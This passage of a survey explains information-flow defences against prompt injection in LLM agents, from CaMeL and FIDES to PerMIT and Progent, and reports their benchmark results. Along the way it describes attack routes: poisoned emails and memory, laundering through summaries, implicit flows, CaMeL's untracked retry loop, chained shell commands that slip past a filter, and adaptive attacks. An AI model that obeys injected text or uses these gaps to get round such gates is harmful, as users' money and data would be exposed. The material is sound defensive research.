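Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to deal with this weakness in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) accepts their criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, saying that the document's name and Bob's email address are in some meeting notes. A quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can replace Bob's address with their own, and the privileged model will send them the document.

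CaMeL's planner receives only the user's request. Before any tool runs, it writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the landlord's invoice, the program would contain much the same four calls as FIDES's plan. A special interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from an email keeps the email among its sources.

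Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user. The list of permitted readers is a second check, because a trusted recipient may still have no right to see a particular document.

CaMeL would therefore label the account number as coming from an email. It could refuse the payment or ask the user about it, but could not verify that the number belonged to the landlord.

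The program can contain conditions and loops, but the planner has to foresee them. If the user asks the assistant to complete whatever tasks an email lists, the planner cannot write the program without reading the list. Kolluri and colleagues write that FIDES may reveal the list and accept a lower level, while CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to what the tools return.

Separating the planner from the data can also improve privacy. Extracting an address from an email is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planner's model would never receive the emails.

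### What CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that, because CaMeL uses two models, it makes about twice as many model calls as an ordinary agent, and that checking ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In the paper's tests, reusing earlier plans and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model reduced token use and delay by up to half.

The policies reduce task completion more than they slow the agent down. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the 16 banking tasks with policies, about half its rate without them. Their own system, Randori, completed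 about twice as many as CaMeL when both enforced policies, and attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Some of CaMeL's loss therefore comes from its own design and policies.

Somebody also has to write and update those policies, a burden the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Willison, after two decades of work on application security, is nervous about any scheme that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

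Garby and colleagues also found a gap in the separation between CaMeL's planner and the data. When a program fails, CaMeL asks for a new one. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter and starts each round with clean labels, even though the round depends on error messages from the previous one. An error message that quoted part of an email could carry low-integrity text to the planner without a label.

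### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so it may read fifty emails before it discovers that the payment at the end is not allowed. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program first. It turns the program into a model with a finite number of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path, to look for one that breaks a rule. One of their sample rules is

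AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every step of every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from a tainted source. The landlord program would fail this check before the assistant searched the inbox.

When a program fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planner and asks for a new program. This can help if the first version left out a step. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a security team must give approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the planner can add the missing request for approval. The planner writes the new program from the user's request and the rule, so it still hasn't read any outside data. But rewriting the program can't produce a trusted account number if the only copy is in an email.

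Checking in advance also causes some false alarms. CaMeLoT does not determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number and may reject a program that would have been safe.

### Plans that use yesterday's results

FIDES and CaMeL protect the planner while it handles one request. *SPA* describes a problem that can arise across two requests. On Monday, a user asks an agent to find an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the agent puts its saved notes into the planner's context, the planner reads the attacker's text from Monday.

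SPA saves each result with its label and a description for later planners. The description records the form of the data, what it represents, why the agent produced it and which request it came from. The planner writes the reason and the meaning before any tool runs, so the attacker's text cannot get into them. On Tuesday, the planner sees that a stored invoice exists and writes a plan to retrieve it, but does not see the account number. The value keeps its old label when the plan retrieves it.

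The planner writes one complete plan for each request, using only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored value, calling a tool, asking a quarantined model, showing something to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. Ordinary code checks the labels throughout the plan before any step runs. If a step breaks a rule, SPA refuses the request without letting the planner try again.

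SPA was tested with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, divided into conversations of two to five requests. Later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed.

| Tasks and setting | Completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, labels not enforced | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, labels enforced | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, labels not enforced | 62.5% | 0.3% |
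| Several requests, labels enforced | 35.3% | 0.2% |

SPA had refused to run the plan in two of the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful in the last row. Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, so these tests show little about what the labels add. They also tested delayed attacks only weakly, because most of the planted instructions were unrelated to a later request.

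The labels did have a clear drawback. With enforcement on, SPA stopped about 53% of the single-request runs because a plan broke the rules, usually by passing outside data to a tool that required a higher level. Unlike FIDES in its AgentDojo tests, SPA requires every input to meet the tool's level, so Tuesday's payment would fail even if the Acme invoice were genuine.

SPA can also hide the tools' descriptions from the planner, because a malicious developer could put instructions there. The planner then describes the tools it needs, and SPA looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of the runs in this mode failed because SPA could not find a match.

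### Protecting individual fields

SPA requires the same integrity level for all of a tool's inputs, although a false recipient can do much more damage than a false comment. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, a gate with a separate rule for each field. Protected fields include the choice of tool, the recipient, the file path and whether someone has approved the action. Other fields may contain untrusted text as long as the tool treats it only as data.

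Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that an attacker may have altered, and the log includes the name of the file that failed. Trusted code can check that the name is a permitted path in the project and release it for use in the file-path field. This endorsement is narrow because the agent still can't use the name to choose a tool or fill any other field. The agent may also quote the log in a comment, but if another agent reads that comment, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.

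CXI requires two further kinds of permission. The first applies to inputs that are instructions, such as a shell command or a change to a program's code. CXI approves a code change as an exact edit to a particular version of the project. The approval no longer holds if the agent alters the edit or applies it to another version.

The second covers making the call. Even if every field in a payment is correct, a hostile email might persuade an agent to pay twice or on the wrong day. CXI therefore issues a permission for one specific call, and the gate uses up that permission before the tool runs. CXI ties all the permissions to a single record of the action, so an agent cannot combine a recipient approved for one payment with an amount approved for another.

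These checks cover different attacks. Of 20 attack cases, a version that judged inputs by their role stopped 12, and a version with separate permissions for each field but no single-use permission for the call stopped 10. The full system stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

Santos-Grueiro also ran 400 coding tasks. The agents completed 231 of them safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got past the gate. Of the rest, 73 failed because the model's output was malformed, 61 because there was no authorisation for the change, and 35 because the authorised change did not solve the task.

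Writing rules for each field takes a lot of work. The policies for 24 types of action covered 149 fields and needed 141 tests. A review of the first version found 18 problems, half of them serious, such as fields that accepted too much untrusted text.

For the landlord's invoice, it is hard to decide what the trusted code should check before it releases the account number. The code can check a file path against the files in the project, and it could check an account number against the user's saved payees. If the user has never paid this landlord, the code can still confirm that the number has ten digits, but the attacker's number would pass the same check.

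### Child agents with tools

A quarantined model cannot look anything up, so if the landlord's email refers to an attachment, the planner has to expect this and fetch the attachment itself. Zhou and colleagues instead let the agent that reads the email keep some of its tools.

In ELBA, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it may have outside itself. ELBA checks the types before running a program and rejects any program that could do something its type does not permit. It applies the low-water-mark rule using LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels as the program runs.

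A program can also start a child agent. The child reads the email and its level falls to 0, but it may still call any tool that accepts level 0. The child returns its answer with a label, and the parent stays at level 2 unless it reads the answer. The parent can pass the answer on unread, for example to a messaging tool that checks the label. An APPA branch is similar, but it may return only a restricted answer, whereas ELBA's child can return free text in a labelled container.

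For the landlord task, a child could open the attachment, search older emails for the lease and compare the account numbers. It would be more likely to find the right account than a model that read only one email. But every source it consulted would be an email, so its answer would still have level 0.

On the same 21 Slack tasks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18, and the two systems were much closer. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call a model again whenever they need to respond to new data.

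The four models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues made the test harder. Whenever a child agent received an attack, they replaced its task with the attacker's instructions, as if the attack had taken complete control of it. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. However, the agents completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks with policies, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

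Haskell's types can also restrict where a value comes from. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked agents to compile lists of computer science papers. ELBA's agent could write an entry to the file only if the entry had a special type, which only a lookup in DBLP, a database of such papers, could produce. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

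A payment tool could use the same method and accept only a "saved payee", a type whose values could come only from the bank's list, so no email could introduce a new account. The assistant could pay a landlord already on the list, as long as it chose the right entry, but it could not make the first payment to a new landlord.

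## When may text be moved up a level?

The landlord's account number arrives in a level 0 email, and none of Biba's rules can raise its level. Under the strict and fixed-level rules, levels never change, and under the low-water-mark rule they only fall. Combining ten level 0 emails that agree on the account number still leaves it at level 0.

Real systems therefore add endorsement, which means treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017, *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*). Endorsement gives up noninterference, but without it agents would do less useful work. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a system that protects an agent's stored notes and switched off the path for moving text up a level. No attack succeeded with or without that path, but the share of tasks completed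 fell from 96% to 77% when it was off.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model for businesses. A company's accounts depend on orders and invoices from outside, so its programs have to read them. Clark and Wilson divided data into constrained items, which must always be valid, and unconstrained items, such as text a customer types. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input must either turn each possible input into valid data or reject it.

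Under the Clark-Wilson model, the system also keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data, and each procedure logs enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it did. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it, a rule called separation of duty. In the FreeBSD example, Jane decided for herself how to check the sales report before raising its level, whereas Clark and Wilson's rules would have required someone else to certify her method first.

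The requirement is hard to apply to an agent because it covers "every possible input". A programmer can meet it for an account number by checking the number against a list of saved payees, since any input either matches or doesn't. Nobody can certify a language model this way, because an attacker can try endless wordings and the model may respond differently to each.

### Who may trigger an endorsement?

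Even a good check can do harm if an attacker controls when it runs or what goes into it. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers studied the equivalent problem for secrecy in 2001. Their rule, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that breaks the rule:

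p := u × s

Here s is secret, p is public and u is low-integrity. If u is 0, p reveals nothing about s, but an attacker who sets u to 1 can read s.

Cecchetti and colleagues added a matching rule for endorsement, with two main conditions. The first is that the decision to endorse must come from a high-integrity context. If the landlord assistant has read the attacker's email, its decision to endorse an account number has level 0 and doesn't count. Ordinary code or a planner that hasn't read the email must decide instead.

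The second condition, transparent endorsement, is that whoever supplied the data must have been able to read it. Cecchetti and colleagues explain this with a password checker. The program has to endorse a guess before comparing it with the real password, because an untrusted person typed the guess. If the program also allows the guess to contain secrets, faulty code could submit the stored password as the guess, and the attacker would log in without knowing the password.

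A customer-service agent could make the same mistake. An attacker asks to change a customer's address and writes, "My security code is the one in my file." The agent looks up the code and enters it in the form. If the system then endorses the form as the customer's own input, the code matches even though the attacker never supplied it.

Kanniwadi and Myers state the combined property, nonmalleable information flow, by comparing two kinds of attacker. A real attacker can alter low-integrity data using secrets that the attacker cannot see, as in the password example. A weaker, ideal attacker cannot. A program p is secure if

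for every real attacker A there is an ideal attacker A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧.

The brackets stand for the program's behaviour and everything the attacker learns, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra ability. Kanniwadi and Myers also proved that, in programs their type checker accepts, a real attacker can do no more than one who interacts with the program only where labels change, so reviewers can concentrate on those points. The proof covers a small programming language, which might suit the code around a model. People still have to judge whether each endorsement is sensible.

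### What could certify free text?

An agent's designer could use several substitutes for a certified procedure. They give different results when the landlord assistant finds two account numbers in the inbox.

| Check | The landlord's number | The attacker's number |
|---|---|---|
| It has ten digits | Passes | Passes |
| It belongs to a saved payee | Passes if the user has saved this landlord | Fails |
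| The user approves it | Passes if the user recognises it | Passes if the user is careless |
| Two independent trusted sources confirm it | Passes if two such sources exist | Fails unless the attacker controls both |
| A model rewrites the email as plain facts | Stays at level 0 | Stays at level 0 |

A format check comes closest to what Clark and Wilson wanted, because a programmer can test it against every possible input. Like the typed answers in FIDES, it limits what a text can contain but does not show that the text is true.

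A person can use knowledge that the computer doesn't have. The user could phone the landlord, and a GitHub maintainer can try to reproduce a reported bug before approving the report. But people get tired of being asked and pay less attention as requests accumulate, and the false account number may be in the fiftieth request. This decline in attention is more worrying than the 93% approval rate that Anthropic found for Claude Code, which doesn't prove carelessness because most of the requests may be harmless.

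Cecchetti and colleagues' first condition also matters for the approval message. If the assistant writes the message after reading the emails, the attacker can influence its wording, and it might say "Confirm your landlord's updated bank details". Ordinary code should write the message instead, and show the exact account number and where it came from.

### Two independent sources

Louck's system, TMA-NM, applies these ideas to long-term memory. When the agent stores an item, a monitor outside the model records its origin. Items from the user or a trusted tool may determine consequential actions, but items from untrusted sources, and anything derived from them, may not.

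The restriction has to survive three ways of hiding an item's origin, which Louck calls laundering:

- The agent summarises a hostile web page, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats text that the attacker gave it.
- The attacker plants several items that agree with one another.

If a consequential action depends on a value from an untrusted item, the gate allows it only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to different organisations or administrative domains, and do not draw on the same data. For example, a company's own supplier register and a confirmation from its bank would count, but two copies of a web page would not. The user's approval covers one use of one tool with a particular value and amount, so an attacker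 cannot change the payee afterwards or repeat the payment.

Louck tested TMA-NM with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old. Without protection, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded. None succeeded against TMA-NM, which still allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. Louck's imitation of CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no protection, but only because it treated everything in memory as trusted, which those systems need not do.

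In a smaller test with three models, Louck let the attacker take over some of the trusted sources.

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two from the same domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two from the same domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% |

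The rule therefore depends on somebody knowing which sources are independent. Two suppliers' registers might look independent even though both suppliers copy their entries from the same database.

It also depends on whether the sources exist. A large company may have several records of a supplier's bank details, but a tenant may have none of a new landlord's apart from the email. The sources would also have to confirm that the account belongs to the landlord, since the attacker's account is presumably real too. Louck has not measured how often two suitable sources are available. TMA-NM asks the user when they aren't, so household payments would probably need the user's approval much of the time.

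### Confirmation labels in PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises stored text to a higher level mainly through approval. It labels what the user types as "typed", and labels tool output, pasted text and summaries of untrusted material as "untrusted". As in FIDES, the planner refers to untrusted text by name and a quarantined model searches it. The planner cannot read the text until someone approves it.

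In one of their examples, the user gives the agent a dentist's phone number. The agent then searches the web for the dentist, and one result contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an attacker. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to the user's sister.

1. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the number. It receives a reference to the result, without the text.
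2. The planner calls the email tool with the sister's address and this reference. The address needs no approval, because the user typed it.
3. The gate looks up the reference and shows the reviewer the exact text, its source and the user's request.
4. If the text is the attacker's instruction, the reviewer rejects it and the agent sends nothing.
5. If the text is the telephone number, the reviewer accepts it. PerMIT sends the email and saves a new copy of the number, labelled "confirmed" for the email tool. The original stays untrusted.

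Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this arrangement and checked them in Lean for a single user. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting state, typed input, random choices and timing. The untrusted text may differ completely. Then

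DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the full record of what PerMIT showed the reviewer and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is the planner's behaviour. An attacker can therefore influence the planner only by changing something in that record. This is noninterference with one deliberate exception, the approval screen. If a tired user approves the attacker's account number, both theorems still formally hold, but the first assumes the user meant to approve it.

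Jiang and colleagues tested language models in place of the user as reviewer. They used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email is meant to make the agent leak private information in a later session. With four models as the agent, between 0% and 10% of attacks succeeded when the gate accepted everything, and none succeeded when a model reviewed the requests. But the reviewing models also rejected between 8% and 32% of legitimate requests. Jiang and colleagues did not search for wordings that would fool the reviewers, so a determined attacker may still succeed.

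They also did not measure how much effort approval would take a person. On the ordinary test tasks, the gate required about one decision per task, which could quickly become tiresome. PerMIT reduces the number of requests by letting the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool, so it is less strict than Louck's single-use approval. Once the user has confirmed the landlord's account for payments, the agent may use it in a later payment, even if the circumstances have changed. The user may also have approved a payee and an amount separately but not together.

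PerMIT lets many users share the work of approval. In the main design, an item becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool after ten people or agents have endorsed it, and later users don't need to check it again. If someone rejects the item, promotion stops and a panel of up to 31 reviewers decides.

Jiang and colleagues calculate the risk from an attacker with two false identities, one of which can sit on the panel, when each honest reviewer catches 60% of harmful items. A harmful item avoids the panel only if eight honest reviewers all miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. It wins a panel vote only if at least 19 of 30 honest reviewers accept it, which has a probability of about 0.83%. The attacker's total chance of success is at most 0.90% per attempt.

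The risk is higher if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the live tests, agents built on a single model wrote and reviewed all the shared knowledge, so their mistakes may have been similar. None of the 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed. With knowledge from a community of 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score on telephone-support tasks rose from 65% to 80%. The score reached 88% with unfiltered knowledge, so the filter may have removed some useful material. Community approval would not help with the landlord's account number, because few other people could confirm it.

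### Cleaning text without raising it

Having a model remove the instructions from an email doesn't make the remaining text trustworthy, because rewriting is the simplest way to launder untrusted text. When Louck tested a memory system that trusted summaries whose source it couldn't trace, 78% of attacks that used the agent's own summaries succeeded.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, lets a model clean the text but leaves its level unchanged. The system has four levels, for the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from the web and tools. Code outside the model enforces five rules, which Shkolnikov calls invariants:

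1. A text's first level depends on how it arrived, and a combination takes the lowest level among its inputs.
2. A level can rise only with a separate authorisation that no text can forge.
3. An action may proceed only if the inputs that control it meet a fixed level.
4. Every stored value carries its own label, so it cannot lose its level in an intermediate step.
5. The instruction with the highest level determines the task.

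The second rule allows endorsement, but cleaning a text does not count as authorisation. The model cleans the lower levels one at a time, from most to least trusted, removing commands and keeping facts. At each level, it is guided by the task and the text it has already cleaned. The program puts each text in a block marked with its level and a random code, so that an attacker cannot fake the marking. The model then answers from these blocks, with instructions to obey only the operator.

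In one example, the operator asks for a summary about the Sydney Opera House, including whether it offers guided tours. A web page mentions tours in several languages and then contains an order for the model to output only "ACCESS GRANTED". The cleaned text keeps the fact about the tours and drops the order. The final answer mentions the tours and attributes this information to "a web source".

Shkolnikov proved that lower-level text cannot change the task or authorise an action. A program checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found no exception, and a further argument extends the result to any number of inputs. The proof applies to any model, because the model takes no part in these decisions. It does not cover the wording of the answer, which Shkolnikov could only test, using Gemma 4 26B, a small open model.

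| Test | Without protection | With cleaning and marked blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted injected instructions | 27% | 94% |
| Resisted planted false facts | 67% | 82% |
| Followed the more trusted source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Attributed facts from the web to their source | 0% | 92% |
| Quality on ordinary tasks | 77% | 73% |

The system kept about 96% of the model's original quality, though this figure comes from only 30 tasks. The improvement on false facts was too small to be statistically clear. Each level of untrusted text requires another model call.

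Shkolnikov then had a second model adapt its attacks to the system. The system resisted 87% of them, both when the attacker had a reconstructed copy of the cleaning step and when it had only the answers. With 30 scenarios in each test, the true rate could be from about 70% to 95%. The successful attacks changed the form or subject of the answer but triggered no outside action. The earlier tests had similar results, with one request to summarise the relationship between two characters producing a haiku.

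Cleaning would not determine which account the landlord assistant should pay. The attacker's account number looks like an ordinary fact, and Shkolnikov's instructions tell the model not to judge whether claims are true, so both the attacker's number and the landlord's could remain in the cleaned text. As in FIDES, the gate would block the payment only if the designer counted the account number among the inputs that control the payment. Otherwise, the money could go to the attacker even though the proof would still hold.

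## What do these schemes guarantee, and how have they fared under attack?

Shkolnikov's proof could hold even if the assistant paid the attacker, so it matters which kinds of influence a guarantee rules out. The table lists three guarantees, from weakest to strongest, as they apply to integrity.

| Guarantee | What hostile text cannot do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy | Get its contents copied into protected data | Influence which calls the agent makes |
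| Termination-insensitive noninterference | Influence the protected results of a run that finishes | Stop the run |
| Noninterference | Influence protected results or stop the run | Change low-integrity results |

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues proved that their taint-tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy. They state the property for secrets. Let the function g describe everything a run does to the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of stored data with the same public part but different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

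d₁ =L d₂ implies g(d₁) =L g(d₂),

where =L means "has the same public part as". As long as the agent makes the same calls, the secrets cannot affect public data. If we turn the lattice upside down, as Sandhu described, the same condition keeps low-integrity data out of high-integrity data.

A payment that takes its amount from an email breaks this condition, because a different email would change the payment. If the assistant pays $900 to a saved account only because the attacker's email told it to, the payment still satisfies the condition, since none of the email's text went into the payment.

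To stop that second payment, the gate needs a separate rule that requires the decision to take a consequential action to have high integrity itself. This rule is a safety property, so a program can enforce it by watching a single run and stopping that run before a forbidden step. Neither rule helps when the attacker wants to prevent an action. An email that falsely says the rent has been paid may persuade the assistant not to pay it, and then the gate has no payment call to check.

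Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for an agent. For secrets, once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call any tool that might write public data. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same context, and it does not cover leaks through channels such as timing or the length of network messages.

### An implicit flow with two branches

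Labels can miss an implicit flow even when the program tracks every assignment. Suppose a planner writes a short program in which two variables, "wait" and "pay", both start as true at level 2.

1. If the email says the rent is due, set "wait" to false.
2. If "wait" is true, set "pay" to false.
3. If "pay" is true, send the rent to the saved account.

A simple tracker lowers a variable's level only when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on low-integrity data.

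| After | Email says the rent is due | Email does not mention rent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | "wait" is false, level 0 | "wait" is true, level 2 |
| Step 2 | "pay" is true, level 2 | "pay" is false, level 2 |
| Step 3 | The assistant pays | The assistant does not pay |

The email determines whether the assistant pays, but "pay" has level 2 in both cases. In the first case, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so the tracker never lowers the level of "pay". J. S. Fenton described this pattern in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter is vulnerable to it. In their example, an agent reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold, even though the interpreter labels the balance secret.

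One solution is to forbid any assignment to a level 2 variable inside a branch that depends on level 0 data. The program then stops at step 1 if the email says the rent is due, and otherwise finishes without paying. This guarantee, called termination-insensitive noninterference, means the email can stop the program but can no longer cause a payment.

### Noninterference when the model is random

A language model may give different replies to the same context, so a guarantee for agents has to compare probabilities. Garby and colleagues do this in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which an agent can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, as does the conversation. Code in a reply runs at the conversation's level, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model writing harmless code.

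Suppose two runs start from the same high-integrity data but different emails. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that they end with the high-integrity result x. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or the rules stop them. The guarantee is that there is a third set of probabilities ω such that

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, with the sum of all ω(x) at most 1.

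For example, three emails might lead to these results:

| Email | Assistant pays | Assistant does not pay | Run does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 70% | 10% |

A and B are compatible, because ω can put 60% on paying and 40% on not paying. The two emails could have the same underlying effect and differ only in which runs failed to finish. A and C are not compatible, because ω would have to put at least 60% on paying and at least 70% on not paying, which adds up to more than 100%, so email C must have changed the decision itself.

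Garby and colleagues proved that every program in the calculus has this property, and checked the proof in Lean. The difference between two runs is at most their average chance of not finishing, which is 10 percentage points for A and B. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical.

The exception for runs that stop can become a serious leak if a program outside the tracked system keeps retrying. Each failure may reveal one bit, such as whether the balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL's retry loop is untracked and could reveal an entire secret this way.

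### What the stronger guarantee costs

The calculus stops some programs that look harmless. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program sends the model a message that x is false and then, if a secret value is true, sends another that x is true. The calculus blocks the second message because the conversation was public and its label would change only if the secret was true. In integrity terms, if an agent tried to send its planner a reminder only when an untrusted email mentioned rent, the calculus would block the reminder. The programmer could lower the conversation's level before the branch, but everything the planner produced afterwards would then have a low level too.

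Retries cause a similar problem. If a plan fails after reading an email, the error message has a low integrity level, and so does any new plan based on it. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in the calculus, therefore tests its plans in an artificial world first and runs only the finished plan on real data. This also keeps the agent from repeating a payment when a later step fails.

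Some tasks still need endorsement, which Randori's planner may write into a plan before reading any outside data. Without endorsement, completed banking runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. But once a plan contains an endorsement, the theorem protects secrecy but not integrity. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori both exploited this lack of integrity protection. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed them. Without endorsement, the calculus blocked the attack.

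### What a correct gate still misses

Gates check tool calls, so they usually don't stop the assistant from giving the user a false answer. If an attacker's email leads the assistant to report the wrong account number, the user may type that number into the bank's website. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from its aims. In one AgentDojo travel task, the benchmark counted an attack on CaMeL as successful because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

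A policy can also allow low-integrity data in an input where it does harm. For example, a rule that protects a message's recipient but not its body would let an assistant ask a colleague to send money to an attacker's account. And if a text's initial label is wrong, the gate will enforce the wrong level even when it works as designed.

Sometimes the policy itself doesn't express what its author meant. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault that appeared in Claude Code in March 2026. Users could list forbidden commands, but when the agent joined several commands into one line, Claude Code checked only the first against the list. Even checking every command might not have been enough, because a rule against opening a file with one command doesn't stop an agent from writing a short Python program that opens it.

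### Existing defences in Biba's terms

Narisetty and colleagues argue that most gates for agents are versions of older ideas, including Biba's. In their view, a gate needs both the low-water-mark rule, to record the contamination, and "no write up", to block the action. They apply the comparison to systems already described here and to FORGE, which checks an agent's actions against logical rules.

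| System | What it enforces | Does a model help to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Separate models for trusted and untrusted text | No |
| CaMeL | Source and reader tags on each value | No |
| FIDES | Integrity and secrecy labels | No |
| RTBAS | Labels on the flow of data | Yes, a model screens the inputs |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | A model writes the rules |
| FORGE | Logical rules for each action | No |

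Progent fits Biba's model least well, because it checks a tool call's name and inputs but not where the inputs came from. If its rules permit payments to a certain account, it allows the payment whether the user or an attacker suggested it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding a record of sources, but a program that has access only to the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned an email into a payment.

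They also found that most of the systems control actions better than they protect secrets or handle implicit flows. Their main criticism is that most published results come from tests using attacks that researchers chose before the defence existed.

### An adaptive test of Progent

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to defeat it. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three settings and paired each task with every attack.

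Progent's rules can change during a task, because the model that writes them also reads the tools' results. The adaptive attack targeted this weakness by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the permitted list. Narisetty and colleagues ran the whole test three times and averaged the results. The last two columns show how many of the user's tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

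| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no protection | Standard attack on Progent | Adaptive attack on Progent | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. The adaptive attack's lower success may be due more to the attack itself than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think its polite disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. In banking, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, or from four to eight successes in 216 runs. They treat the rise as noise, though the counts are too small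 to settle whether it is.

The unprotected agent also resisted every attack in workspace, so the results there are not evidence of Progent's effectiveness. In one run, the agent read a calendar entry containing an instruction to forward a security code, ignored the instruction and listed the day's appointments. Excluding workspace, the average attack success rate would be about 39% with no protection and, with Progent, about 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

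The small differences between the three runs show that the result is repeatable, not that it would hold for other tasks, since each run used the same cases and settings. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge several further limits:

- They tested one defence, one weak model and one handwritten attack.
- They left out AgentDojo's travel tasks, where the small model got stuck in long loops.
- They did not use an attack that a computer had optimised with full access to the model.
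- They did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that Progent already permitted.

The last of these matters most for a gate, because an attacker who uses only permitted actions doesn't need to defeat it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same approach, but they present the result as preliminary and not as proof.

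### Why fixed benchmarks mislead

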